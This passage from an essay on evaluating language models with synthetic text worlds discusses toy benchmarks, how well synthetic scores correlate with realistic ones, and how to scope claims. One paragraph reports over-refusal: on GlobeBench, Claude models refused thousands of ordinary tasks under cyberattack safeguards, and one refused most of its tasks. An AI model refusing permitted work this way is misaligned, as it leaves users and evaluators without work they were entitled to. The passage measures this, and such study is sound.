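A more modest defence of toy worlds is that they work like unit tests, which programmers write to check one small part of a program. A failure is a warning sign, but a success still has to be confirmed on real data. Tamari (2023) took a similar approach in *What's my model inside of?*, using text-based games to build a benchmark that identified limitations of the leading models of the time. *Dialogue Games for Benchmarking Language Understanding* emphasises another advantage of constructed tasks, which is that they can test understanding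 separately from recall of general knowledge.

There is good evidence that models can do well on a set of tasks and much worse on new combinations of them. bAbI is a set of short, computer-generated stories in which people walk between rooms and pick things up. In *Dyna-bAbI*, Tamari, Richardson and colleagues (2021) tested models that had scored above 99% on the original tasks on new combinations. For instance, a model might have learned to track objects and to work out whom "he" refers to in separate stories, and now had to do both in one. Accuracy fell by 30 to 50% for models pretrained on ordinary text and by 50 to 80% for the others.

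A failed task is a less reliable warning than a failed unit test. When a unit test fails, the programmer knows exactly what the function should have received and returned. A language model can fail an invented task because the format is strange, because it can't use background knowledge that would help in the real version, as can happen in SynthWorlds, or because of the software around the model, as on ARC-AGI-3. In the pulley study, some errors may come from misreading TikZ.

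Some failures on GlobeBench have still other causes. Four Claude models refused 3,696 requests in total, nearly all because of safeguards against cyberattacks, and the headline scores count these refusals as failures. Claude Fable 5 refused 1,309 of the 1,632 tasks and scored 7.3%, although it passed about 37% of those it didn't refuse. Across all models, about 23% of wrong answers had missing or unsupported fields but no incorrect values. Some of those omissions may show that a model lost track of the environment, but others may just be poor guesses about how much detail the environment would return.

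Whether a failure or a success is more informative also depends on the claim. One solid example is enough to show that training on text alone can produce a representation of state, and Othello-GPT provides it. If the claim is that a model reliably tracks state, a single solid counterexample refutes it. The unit-test comparison suits this kind of reliability claim, as long as the evaluator has checked that the model can read the format, has the facts it needs and gave an answer.

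### Do synthetic scores track realistic ones?

The third inference would be safer if synthetic and realistic tasks ranked models in the same order. Researchers have checked this mostly for question answering and long-document tasks, with mixed results.

Liu, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Do Question Answering Modeling Improvements Hold Across Benchmarks?*, trained and tested 20 modelling approaches on each of 32 benchmarks and measured the "concurrence" between benchmarks, meaning the correlation between their results. Benchmarks written by people mostly had high concurrence with one another, but the synthetic benchmark bAbI had low concurrence with them. However, the team also built synthetic benchmarks that had little linguistic structure but ranked the approaches in much the same order as SQuAD, a popular set of questions about Wikipedia passages. These worked because they rewarded skills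 that also help on SQuAD, such as matching words between the question and the passage. Results on a synthetic test can therefore predict results on a realistic one that it doesn't resemble, possibly because the same shortcut works on both.

The harder combinations in *Dyna-bAbI* also had high concurrence with SQuAD, unlike the original bAbI tasks. Both versions use the same toy world of people, rooms and objects, so the main problem with bAbI must have been that its questions were too easy to show differences between models, rather than that its world was too simple.

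Studies of long documents have found similar results. *HELMET* (2024) reports that synthetic tasks generally correlate less with practical tasks than tasks built on retrieved documents do, but that more complex and noisier synthetic tasks correlate better. For example, finding a fact hidden among similar facts is a better predictor than finding one hidden among irrelevant essays. *CoPE* (2026) compares methods for handling long texts and finds that all of them are nearly perfect on two synthetic retrieval tasks at lengths up to 64,000 tokens. Scores on those two tasks therefore can't predict how the methods will perform on realistic tasks, where they differ considerably.

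Two other correlations are easy to misread. *Generalizable LLM Learning of Graph Synthetic Data with Post-training Alignment* (2025) reports a correlation of −0.336 between performance on synthetic graph problems and on real-world tasks. The models had trained on such problems, so the figure is better evidence of whether that training transfers than of whether an untrained model's score is a good predictor. *Grounding Synthetic Data Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.743 between machine-written and human-written benchmarks, but the machine-written questions were about real documents, not an invented world. When one model wrote questions that were too easy, the correlation dropped to 0.276.

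Scores on realistic benchmarks don't necessarily predict performance on other tasks either. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Gevers and Daelemans (2026) tested 23 models on four well-known commonsense benchmarks and on eight practical tasks that require social, temporal or physical reasoning. The benchmark scores consistently predicted performance on only a narrow subset of the eight tasks, and revised versions predicted no better. An evaluator who distrusts synthetic tests and chooses a realistic one still has to infer from its results how models will perform on other tasks.

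Even a perfect correlation means only that the models have the same order and relative spacing on both tasks. If three models score 90, 70 and 50% in an invented world and 30, 20 and 10% on a realistic task, the correlation is 1, but the best model's 90% doesn't show that it can do the realistic task. High correlations can also arise because larger models do better at almost everything. Gevers and Daelemans guard against this by predicting each model family's results from those of the other families, a check that studies of world models could easily adopt.

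### Choosing the types and wording the claim

An evaluator can avoid most of these problems by planning the test around the claim.

1. Write down the claim first, including the tasks it is supposed to cover. "Has a world model" is too vague to sample from. "Can predict the effects of actions in text environments with fixed rules" is narrow enough.

2. List the ways in which those tasks differ. The studies above suggest what the question asks for, how far an action's effects spread, how long ago the deciding event happened, who is acting, and how much irrelevant material there is. Choose types that combine these differently, at random if the list is long enough, and let someone outside the team propose a few.

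3. Spend the budget on types before items. If creating a new type costs as much as writing C extra items, the best number of items per type is about √C · (0.5/0.15), using the standard deviations from the example. For C = 100, that is 33. Thirty-three items are too few to say much about any single type, so a type that matters for its own sake needs more.

4. For each type, include a control that would expose a failure with a boring cause: an easy question in the same format, a version with all the background facts supplied, and a count of refusals and unreadable answers.

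5. Give some of the synthetic types a realistic counterpart that asks for the same thing. The average difference between the pairs is an estimate of d, though contamination can make the realistic version look easier than it is.

6. Before testing the last few types, write down a prediction of the model's scores on them. If the predictions are poor, the claim is too broad.

7. Report the score for each type, and calculate the standard error from the spread between types.

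The wording can then follow from what the evaluator tested. The figures here are invented.

| Test | A claim of about the right size |
|---|---|
| 1,200 questions about the frog's pad | The model names the frog's pad after random sequences of up to 50 calls. |
| Four types of question about the pond | The model answers four types of question about a five-pad pond, with its lowest score, 0.61, on planning. |
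| 30 types across ten invented text worlds | The model averages 0.70 ± 0.06 on text worlds like these, and could be 0.3 higher or lower on a new type. |
| The same 30 types, 12 of them with realistic counterparts | The model also scores about 0.12 lower on realistic versions of 12 of these types. |
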